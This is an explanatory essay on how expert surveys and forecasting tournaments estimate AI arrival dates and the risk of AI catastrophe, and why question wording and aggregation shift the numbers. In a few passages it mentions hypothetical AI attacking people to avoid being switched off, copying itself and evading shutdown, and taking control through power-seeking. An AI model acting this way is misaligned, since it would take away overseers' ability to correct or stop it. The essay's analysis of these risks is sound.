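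### Every task or every occupation

The companion question asks when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, so full automation of occupations should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. But respondents put full automation 69 years later in the 2023 survey and 56 years later in the 2024 survey.

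Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ so much. In 2023 the median chance of automation within 20 years was 30 percent for tasks and 2 percent for occupations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, which may explain some of the gap, but not much. For the instruction alone to explain it, respondents would have to think that disruption would prevent automation more than nine times out of ten.

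The lead-in to the question is a more promising explanation. Before forecasting the automation of all occupations, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job they expect to be among the last automated. This draws attention to the hardest cases. The question about tasks has no such list, so people may picture ordinary tasks and overlook the ones that are hard to automate. Definitions may also contribute, if people think of an occupation as more than its tasks.

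Here it is more plausible that answers shift partly because respondents have a range of probabilities in mind. Someone who finds anything from 2 to 30 percent defensible could answer at either end, depending on the examples she has just considered. If she were sure of 30 percent, thinking about surgeons would give her little reason to change her answer. On this account, answers change easily because the odds are unknown, and the wording of the question determines the direction.

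Other results suggest that respondents are not firmly committed to their distant dates. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved earlier by an average of one year, while the date for all tasks moved by 13 years and the date for all occupations by 48. Researchers also estimated how far their own field had come towards human level during their careers. Extending that rate gave a median wait of 19 years, compared with 24 for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. Only 7.6 percent said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so most probably worked out their answers on the spot.

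When respondents hold their beliefs loosely, the headline date depends heavily on how the results are reported. Adamczewski found that the earlier date, for tasks, has received far more coverage than the date for occupations. When he combined the two questions and used medians instead of averages, the same answers gave a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103, which moves the headline date 26 years later. He has little confidence that medians are the better choice, and anyone who thinks the lead-in distorts the occupations question would have reason not to combine the two. Still, the coverage has made AI researchers as a group look more confident of an early date than their answers justify.

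### When 50 percent means "I don't know"

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin pointed out that some people who answer "50 percent" mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea, and aren't estimating a probability. Their answer looks like a forecast of even odds or the cautious report of a worst-case forecaster, but it comes from a habit of speech rather than a dislike of unknown odds.

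Suppose 70 people give considered answers spread evenly from zero to 20 percent, and 30 others answer 50 percent because they don't know. The median of the considered answers is 10 percent. Including the other 30 raises the median to about 14 percent and the average to 22 percent. The median is less affected than the average until more than half the group answers 50 percent, when the median jumps to 50 percent.

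In the AI Impacts surveys, respondents can answer "50 percent" only when asked for the probability of AI within a given number of years. The other format asks for the year when the odds are even, so the question already supplies that number. If fifty-fifty answers were common, they would raise the probabilities given for 10 and 20 years and make AI seem closer. Those probabilities were lower than the year answers imply, so fifty-fifty answers can't explain why asking for probabilities produces later dates.

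The spread of the answers also limits how many respondents could have said 50 percent because they had no idea. For the automation of all occupations within 20 years, 85 percent of respondents gave a chance of 30 percent or less, so at most about 15 percent could have said 50. For all tasks within ten years, the 85th-percentile answer was exactly 50 percent. Some of the people who gave that answer may have had no idea, but leaving out everyone who gave it would barely change the median of 10 percent.

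The 40-year question about tasks is more vulnerable, because its median is exactly 50 percent. If enough people chose 50 to mean "don't know", their answers could hold the median there even if everyone else leaned higher or lower. The 40-year answers also strongly influence the date of even odds in this format. The published percentiles don't show how many people chose exactly 50, but Grace and colleagues have released the anonymised answers, so anyone could count them.

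Their survey also has questions with five verbal answers, the middle one being "even chance". Respondents judged an argument that AI could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years by taking over research. The median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was "even chance", as it would be if many people didn't know. But when respondents judged whether AI systems in 2028 would be able to explain their own choices truthfully, only 20 percent chose the middle option and 61 percent chose one of the two below it. These researchers evidently don't choose the middle option whenever a question is hard, though they may do so more often when it is abstract.

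### A panel that forecasts its own agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer new questions every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round held between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Panelists first estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median was 80 percent for both experts and superforecasters. Panelists then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it did. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

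It would be easy to read 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. But the date leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel won't agree before 2100. To put it back, one multiplies:

chance by a given year = chance of agreement before 2100 × chance by that year if agreement comes.

The chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. It is 20 percent by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065, so it reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. For superforecasters, the chance is 40 percent by 2047. These figures are approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't give the median of what each person would have answered.

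The missing 20 percent covers several futures. AGI might never arrive, or arrive after 2100. It might arrive without convincing half the panel, since panelists could argue for years about whether it outperforms professionals in the last few occupations. The panel might also no longer exist. A respondent who expects AGI in 2035 followed by a long dispute should give a date much later than 2035.

The AI Impacts date also has a hidden condition, that science continues without major disruption. A war or a ban on AI research could therefore delay AI without making the forecast wrong. The dates are also hard to reconcile because their definitions differ. High-level machine intelligence has to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. The panel's AGI doesn't have to do physical work, and it can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and cost five times as much as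 a person. The panel's target is mostly easier, yet its date is later, even though the panel answered 16 months after the latest AI Impacts survey. The need for agreement and the choice of respondents may each explain some of this.

Another question in the same series shows how forecasts of agreement can mislead. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each of several descriptions of AI progress in December 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* argues that a panelist who thinks 30 percent of the panel would choose a description should answer 30, whether they are 51 or 99 percent sure. The answer therefore isn't the probability that the described scenario will happen. According to an update in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute later changed its wording to say that the average expert expects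 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The criticism only partly applies to the AGI question, which does ask for a probability, but that probability is still one of agreement.

### How the panel's short-term forecasts are doing

One of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 already looks too low. The panel was asked how long a software task an AI model would be able to complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The record, kept by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

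On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median, and the experts' median implied only 18 more minutes of progress in over seven months. Anyone who answered in the last three days could have known about the result, so the low medians are slightly harder to excuse.

The experts gave even odds that the record would reach eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters chose 2028 and the public 2037. Eight hours is about 2.6 times Mythos's result, and the record had just doubled during the survey. The forecasts may still prove accurate, since longer tasks could be harder. So far, the evidence suggests that forecasters underestimated progress here, as Todd found on other benchmarks. We can't tell from this whether the same people's dates for AGI are also too late, because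 AGI depends on skills that software tasks don't measure.

Panelists' views of AI's long-term importance have shifted too, though unevenly. In mid-2025 and again in this round, they rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15 percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11 percent lowered it by more than one level. Some of those who lowered it will have had good reasons, but that many large drops during nine months of rapid progress suggests that part of the movement is noise.

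### Broad dates and unknown odds

Philosopher Toby Ord argues that forecasters should stop reducing their views to a single year. Well-informed people disagree by decades, and anyone who insists on a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are wrong. Ord also notes that many forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent advocate of early dates, considers 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work. But he gives only a 27 percent chance that it arrives by then, and a 10 percent chance that it arrives after 2050.

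Ord's median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80 percent chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. He worries that a listener who hears "four years" will understand "three to five", and will write off the forecaster when nothing happens. A single date also leads to poor plans. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect still keeps about four-fifths of its expected value, but someone who planned around one early date would never start writing it.

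Some who accept Ord's broad range still think most people should prepare for early arrival, because the world would be least ready then and extra work could do the most good. Their argument is about how to act on the forecast and doesn't weaken his case for stating a range. Adamczewski similarly recommends that surveys report the years by which AI has a 20 and an 80 percent chance of arriving, instead of the year by which it has an even chance.

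A broad range of dates is different from unknown odds. A radioactive atom with a half-life of 12 years has an 80 percent chance of decaying between about 2 and 40 years from now, yet physicists know the odds for every year precisely. Ord's one in five is also a single probability, even though the dates around it are spread over a century. A forecaster who felt that the odds themselves were unknown would have to give a range of probabilities, such as "between 5 and 35 percent within five years".

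Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys give single numbers, so their answers don't show whether someone who says 20 percent is confident of it or picked it from a wide range. Asking each respondent for a lowest and a highest probability would show this. If the gaps between question formats, and between tasks and occupations, were smaller among people who gave narrow ranges, that would be good evidence that unknown odds make survey dates more sensitive to how the question is asked. It is hard to reward people for giving an honest range, but that wouldn't matter here because surveys don't score their respondents.

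## What expert panels say about the risk of an AI catastrophe

Surveys can estimate the probability of disasters that no exchange could pay out on. The most thorough attempt for AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other sources of danger. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce agreed estimates, but the two groups' estimates for AI were still far apart at the end.

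### Four stages and little agreement

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, and again after the organisers merged these into mixed teams. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage.

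The organisers paid cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful. On questions about dates after 2030, they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, a method that *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes for questions whose answers won't be known in time. Participants gave their own forecasts separately.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the final medians. A catastrophe means AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Extinction includes any outcome where AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

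| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, 30 AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, 29 AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI specialists' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters'. For 2100, it is only 8 times as high, but the gap in percentage points grows from 0.02 to 2.6. Which comparison matters depends on whether a decision depends on the ratio or on the absolute risk.

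Sceptics argued that AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. Worried participants replied that AI could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, and might attack people to stop them from switching it off. Yet the groups' medians imply fairly similar chances that a catastrophe would end in extinction. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe gives 18 percent for superforecasters and 25 percent for specialists by 2100. This is approximate, but it suggests that the groups disagree mainly about whether AI will kill people on a vast scale.

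The two groups agreed closely about natural dangers such as asteroids, which both thought had about a 0.004 percent chance of wiping out humanity by 2100. Geological and astronomical records give some idea of those odds, and nothing comparable exists for AI. Karger takes the agreement as evidence that specialists don't exaggerate every small risk. It is also the closest these surveys come to comparing known and unknown odds, since the same people answered both questions for the same date. The groups disagreed much more about AI, where the odds are unknown, but the comparison can't show whether either group's AI forecast is too high or too low.

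Before any discussion, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5 percent, and the AI specialists' was 6 percent. By the end, these had fallen to 0.38 and 3 percent, leaving the specialists' median about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger puts little weight on the shift, partly because participants influenced one another, which makes ordinary tests of statistical significance unreliable. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also points out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. If worried specialists were more likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

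Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, which fits this explanation. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. Several participants blamed the procedure instead. One had forgotten the arguments by the time replies came more than a week later, and another wanted live conversations instead of comment threads.

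After the tournament, the institute asked participants to estimate the risk of human extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. The tournament had asked about extinction caused by AI, but the new question did not name a cause. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI specialists' from 2 to 6 percent. Hadshar attributes the increase to the assumption of AGI. The change of question could also explain all of it, because the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause were already 1 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for specialists in all fields.

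### A follow-up with chosen opponents

The Forecasting Research Institute then recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and had them try to work out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group, all specialists, gave a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent.

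This 167-fold gap is a poor measure of how divided informed people are, because the institute chose participants for their strongly opposed views. People with such firm views may also be unusually hard to persuade, so their continued disagreement is weak evidence of how a typical specialist would respond to the same arguments.

The project was better suited to finding out why the groups disagreed. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it, and Karger thinks they understood one another's arguments by the end. They looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. On average, the answer to even the best of these questions would have narrowed the gap by only about one percentage point.

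One such question was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If it did, the sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk from about 0.1 percent to 1 percent. But they gave this only a 1 percent chance, so the expected increase was less than 0.01 percentage points.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics saw a 90 percent chance, and the worried group an 88 percent chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95 percent of economically important areas of mental work. The sceptics also saw a 30 percent chance, and the worried group a 40 percent chance, that AI would cause a very bad outcome within the next 1,000 years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population with a large fall in wellbeing. They agreed partly because this question covered more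 than extinction, but the sceptics evidently think serious harm from AI is fairly likely given enough time.

### The first resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On four AI benchmarks, progress was faster than either group had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results.

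| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on the academic test MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results came from better language models, so together they are little more evidence for the experts' view of AI progress than one surprising result would be. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of that view.

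Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and both groups were too optimistic. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

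The institute also checked whether participants with better short-term forecasts had different views on long-term risk. The correlations were close to zero, and none were statistically significant. The accuracy scores cover subjects as different as hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so they might mask a link between predicting AI progress well and fearing AI. So far, though, the results give no good reason to prefer either group's estimate.

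In an earlier finding that seemed to favour the sceptics, the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other participants' answers gave a median probability of 0.088 percent for extinction through AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI specialists gave 0.24 percent. But that group of specialists contained only five people. The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting one another, which is a different skill from predicting what AI will do, and many of them had spent years discussing forecasts together.

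More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9 percent.

### One percentage, several disasters

Other estimates are often much higher than the tournament's. Hadshar lists estimates of 10 percent from Toby Ord and 5 percent from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, but also one of 0.0005 percent. In 2022, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, put the risk at 25 percent. These numbers refer to different events and deadlines.

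| Source | Estimate | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.38% | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 |
| Metaculus | 1.9% | AI catastrophe kills at least 95% of people | 2100 |
| Tournament AI specialists | 3% | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 |
| Carlsmith | 5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 |
| Ord | 10% | AI destroys humanity's long-term potential | 2120 |
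| Samotsvety | 25% | AI with the wrong goals takes control | 2100 |

Differences in deadlines explain little of the range in the estimates. If the yearly risk were constant from 2022, Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent by 2070 would become about 8 percent by 2100. That increase is small, given that the highest estimate in the table is more than sixty times the lowest.

The choice of event matters more. If AI took control but let people live, Samotsvety's event would have happened and Metaculus's would not. For this difference alone to explain the gap between 25 and 1.9 percent, only about one takeover in thirteen would have to kill at least 95 percent of people. The tournament's medians suggested that about a fifth or a quarter of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, an even worse outcome than losing 95 percent of people. Applying those fractions to Samotsvety's estimate gives a 4 to 6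 percent chance of extinction, two to three times the Metaculus figure. This is only a rough guide, because a takeover isn't the same as a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but it suggests that the two groups' beliefs differ much less than their headline numbers.

Carlsmith's estimates show how easily readers can mix up events. Hadshar's comparison for catastrophes includes his figure of about 14 percent by 2070. He multiplied a 65 percent chance that people can build sufficiently capable AI by 80 percent that they have strong reasons to use it, 40 percent that safe versions are much harder to build, and 65 percent that some systems then seek power in harmful ways:

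0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 13.5 percent.

The last step requires damage of roughly a trillion dollars, but no deaths. The tournament's catastrophe requires about 800 million.

In the AI Impacts surveys, a question about a narrower risk produced a higher estimate. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents estimated the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent. The second outcome is only one of the ways the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Naming a cause may make the disaster easier to imagine. Because the medians fall on round numbers such as 5 and 10, a small change in how people feel can also double the published figure.

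Differences between respondents are harder to remove. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. People already worried about AI may therefore be overrepresented among the experts. Karger also mentions possible biases in the other direction. The most worried specialists may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks weren't serious, so those who did take part may be more worried than superforecasters in general.

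### Two percent or one in 30 million

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2 percent, between the superforecasters' median and the specialists'. Researchers then showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities and asked again. The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5 percent to one in 15 million.

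The second version gave people examples and expressed probabilities as "1 in X" instead of percentages. Either change could have lowered the answers. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may type 1 percent because it is the smallest whole number above zero. If that person would have chosen one in a million from a list, the format alone has raised the estimate 10,000-fold. Such respondents, like people who say "50 percent" when they have no idea, don't mean the number literally.

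The lower figure, one in 30 million, isn't clearly better. When Karger's team removed the rarest events from the list of examples, several people chose the lowest probability left. They seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything here", so the figure may partly reflect which examples the researchers chose. An experiment would need four groups, with and without examples in each format, to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the format.

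Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave an example of the same problem outside a survey. She described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15 percent, five times the AI specialists' median in the tournament.

As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or specialists. An employee there guessed that it would affect both groups less than the public, since specialists had mostly thought about the subject before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A commenter replied that the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker effect could cut expert estimates a thousandfold.

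The superforecasters' median for extinction through AI by 2030 was 0.0001 percent, or one in a million, so at least half of them were willing to enter very small numbers. Their 0.38 percent for 2100 is therefore unlikely to be just a reluctance to go below 1 percent. The specialists' 3 percent is harder to judge. Four of the seven earlier estimates of AI risk listed in the tournament's background material were 5 percent, and specialists who were unsure may have stayed close to that number.

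### Five experts, three averages

A panel's headline figure also depends on how the organisers combine the answers. Suppose five experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 50 percent. The mean is 15.2 percent and the median is 5 percent. A third method converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

(0.0010 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 1)^(1/5) = 0.042.

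The geometric mean of the experts' odds is 0.042 to 1, or a probability of 4.0 percent. The table shows what happens to the mean when one expert changes an answer.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% | 15.2% | 5% | 4.0% |
| Lowest answer becomes one in a million | 15.2% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Highest answer becomes 90% | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |

As with the AI Impacts dates, extreme doubt barely affects the mean. But if the sceptic's answer moved from 0.1 percent to one in a million only because the survey switched to "1 in X", the geometric mean would fall fourfold without any change in belief. Neither change affects the median, but it can be sensitive to who takes part. It falls from 5 to 3 percent if the expert who answered 50 percent leaves, and rises to 12.5 percent if the one who answered 0.1 percent leaves instead.

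No method is right in every case. The mean suits a reader who thinks one of the five experts is right but has no idea which, because giving each answer a 20 percent chance of being right produces 15.2 percent overall. The geometric mean of odds has the advantage that if new evidence leads every expert to double their odds, the combined odds also double, which isn't generally true of the mean.

The tournament used medians. On its resolved questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. That is good evidence for using medians on questions about technology over the next few years, but weaker evidence for using them on a question about extinction, where participants may all share a mistake that combining their answers would preserve.

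### Are the numbers fit for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on any of these estimates. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

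One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. Forecasters have compared AI risk to the extinction of animal species and to the Industrial Revolution, but neither comparison helps much in estimating whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency falls with size, but no such theory exists for AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which they might support with a record of accurate predictions.

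Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't help us judge their estimates for very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, telling the two apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. Someone could therefore have an excellent record and still overstate tiny risks by a factor of thousands.

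Those enormous numbers depend on the mix of questions, most of which aren't about rare events. If every event instead had a true probability of one in 10,000, 300 independent questions could be enough to show that a forecaster who always said 1 percent was too high. If none of the events happened, the forecasts would very probably be too high, because 300 events with a true 1 percent chance would all fail to happen only about 5 percent of the time. Researchers could test people on rare events this way, and the institute has begun work on low-probability forecasts. It would still take about 30,000 questions to show that one in 10,000 is too high when the truth is one in a million. Even people with a perfect record of forecasting lightning strikes and plane crashes might not forecast AI risks accurately.

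Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect overestimates. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They also argue that an unsure forecaster should report the top of her range, because the logarithmic score sets no limit on the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens. This advice is right if she judges each report by its worst case, as in the earlier examples with the Brier score. If she instead weights the possibilities by their plausibility, she should report their average, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note. The average can still be far above the middle value. Someone who thinks that 0.01, 0.1 and 10 percent are equally plausible should report 3.4 percent.

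They leave possible underestimates aside because, they argue, people who want to restrict AI have to prove their case. That argument concerns the burden of proof and doesn't show that the estimates are too high. They also write that policymakers who use any of the numbers should prefer forecasting experts' estimates to AI experts'. Superforecasters did worse on the resolved questions about AI benchmarks, which weakens that advice, though those questions concern capabilities and not disasters.

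Forecasters can accept much of this and still publish numbers. Karger mainly replies that policymakers already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. A legislator who calls AI risk "high" could mean 2 percent or 40 percent, and nobody can dispute the figure unless it is stated. Karger recommends trying both groups' figures in any decision, without claiming that either group is right or that the truth lies between them. If a policy makes sense when the risk is 3 percent but not when it is 0.3 percent, its supporters should admit that it depends on an unresolved dispute.

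A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. They favour policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. A stricter standard of evidence would have to apply to both claims.

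People who disagree about the probability may still agree on what to do. Hadshar reports that tournament participants were asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 extra researchers, among efforts to prevent existential risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share.
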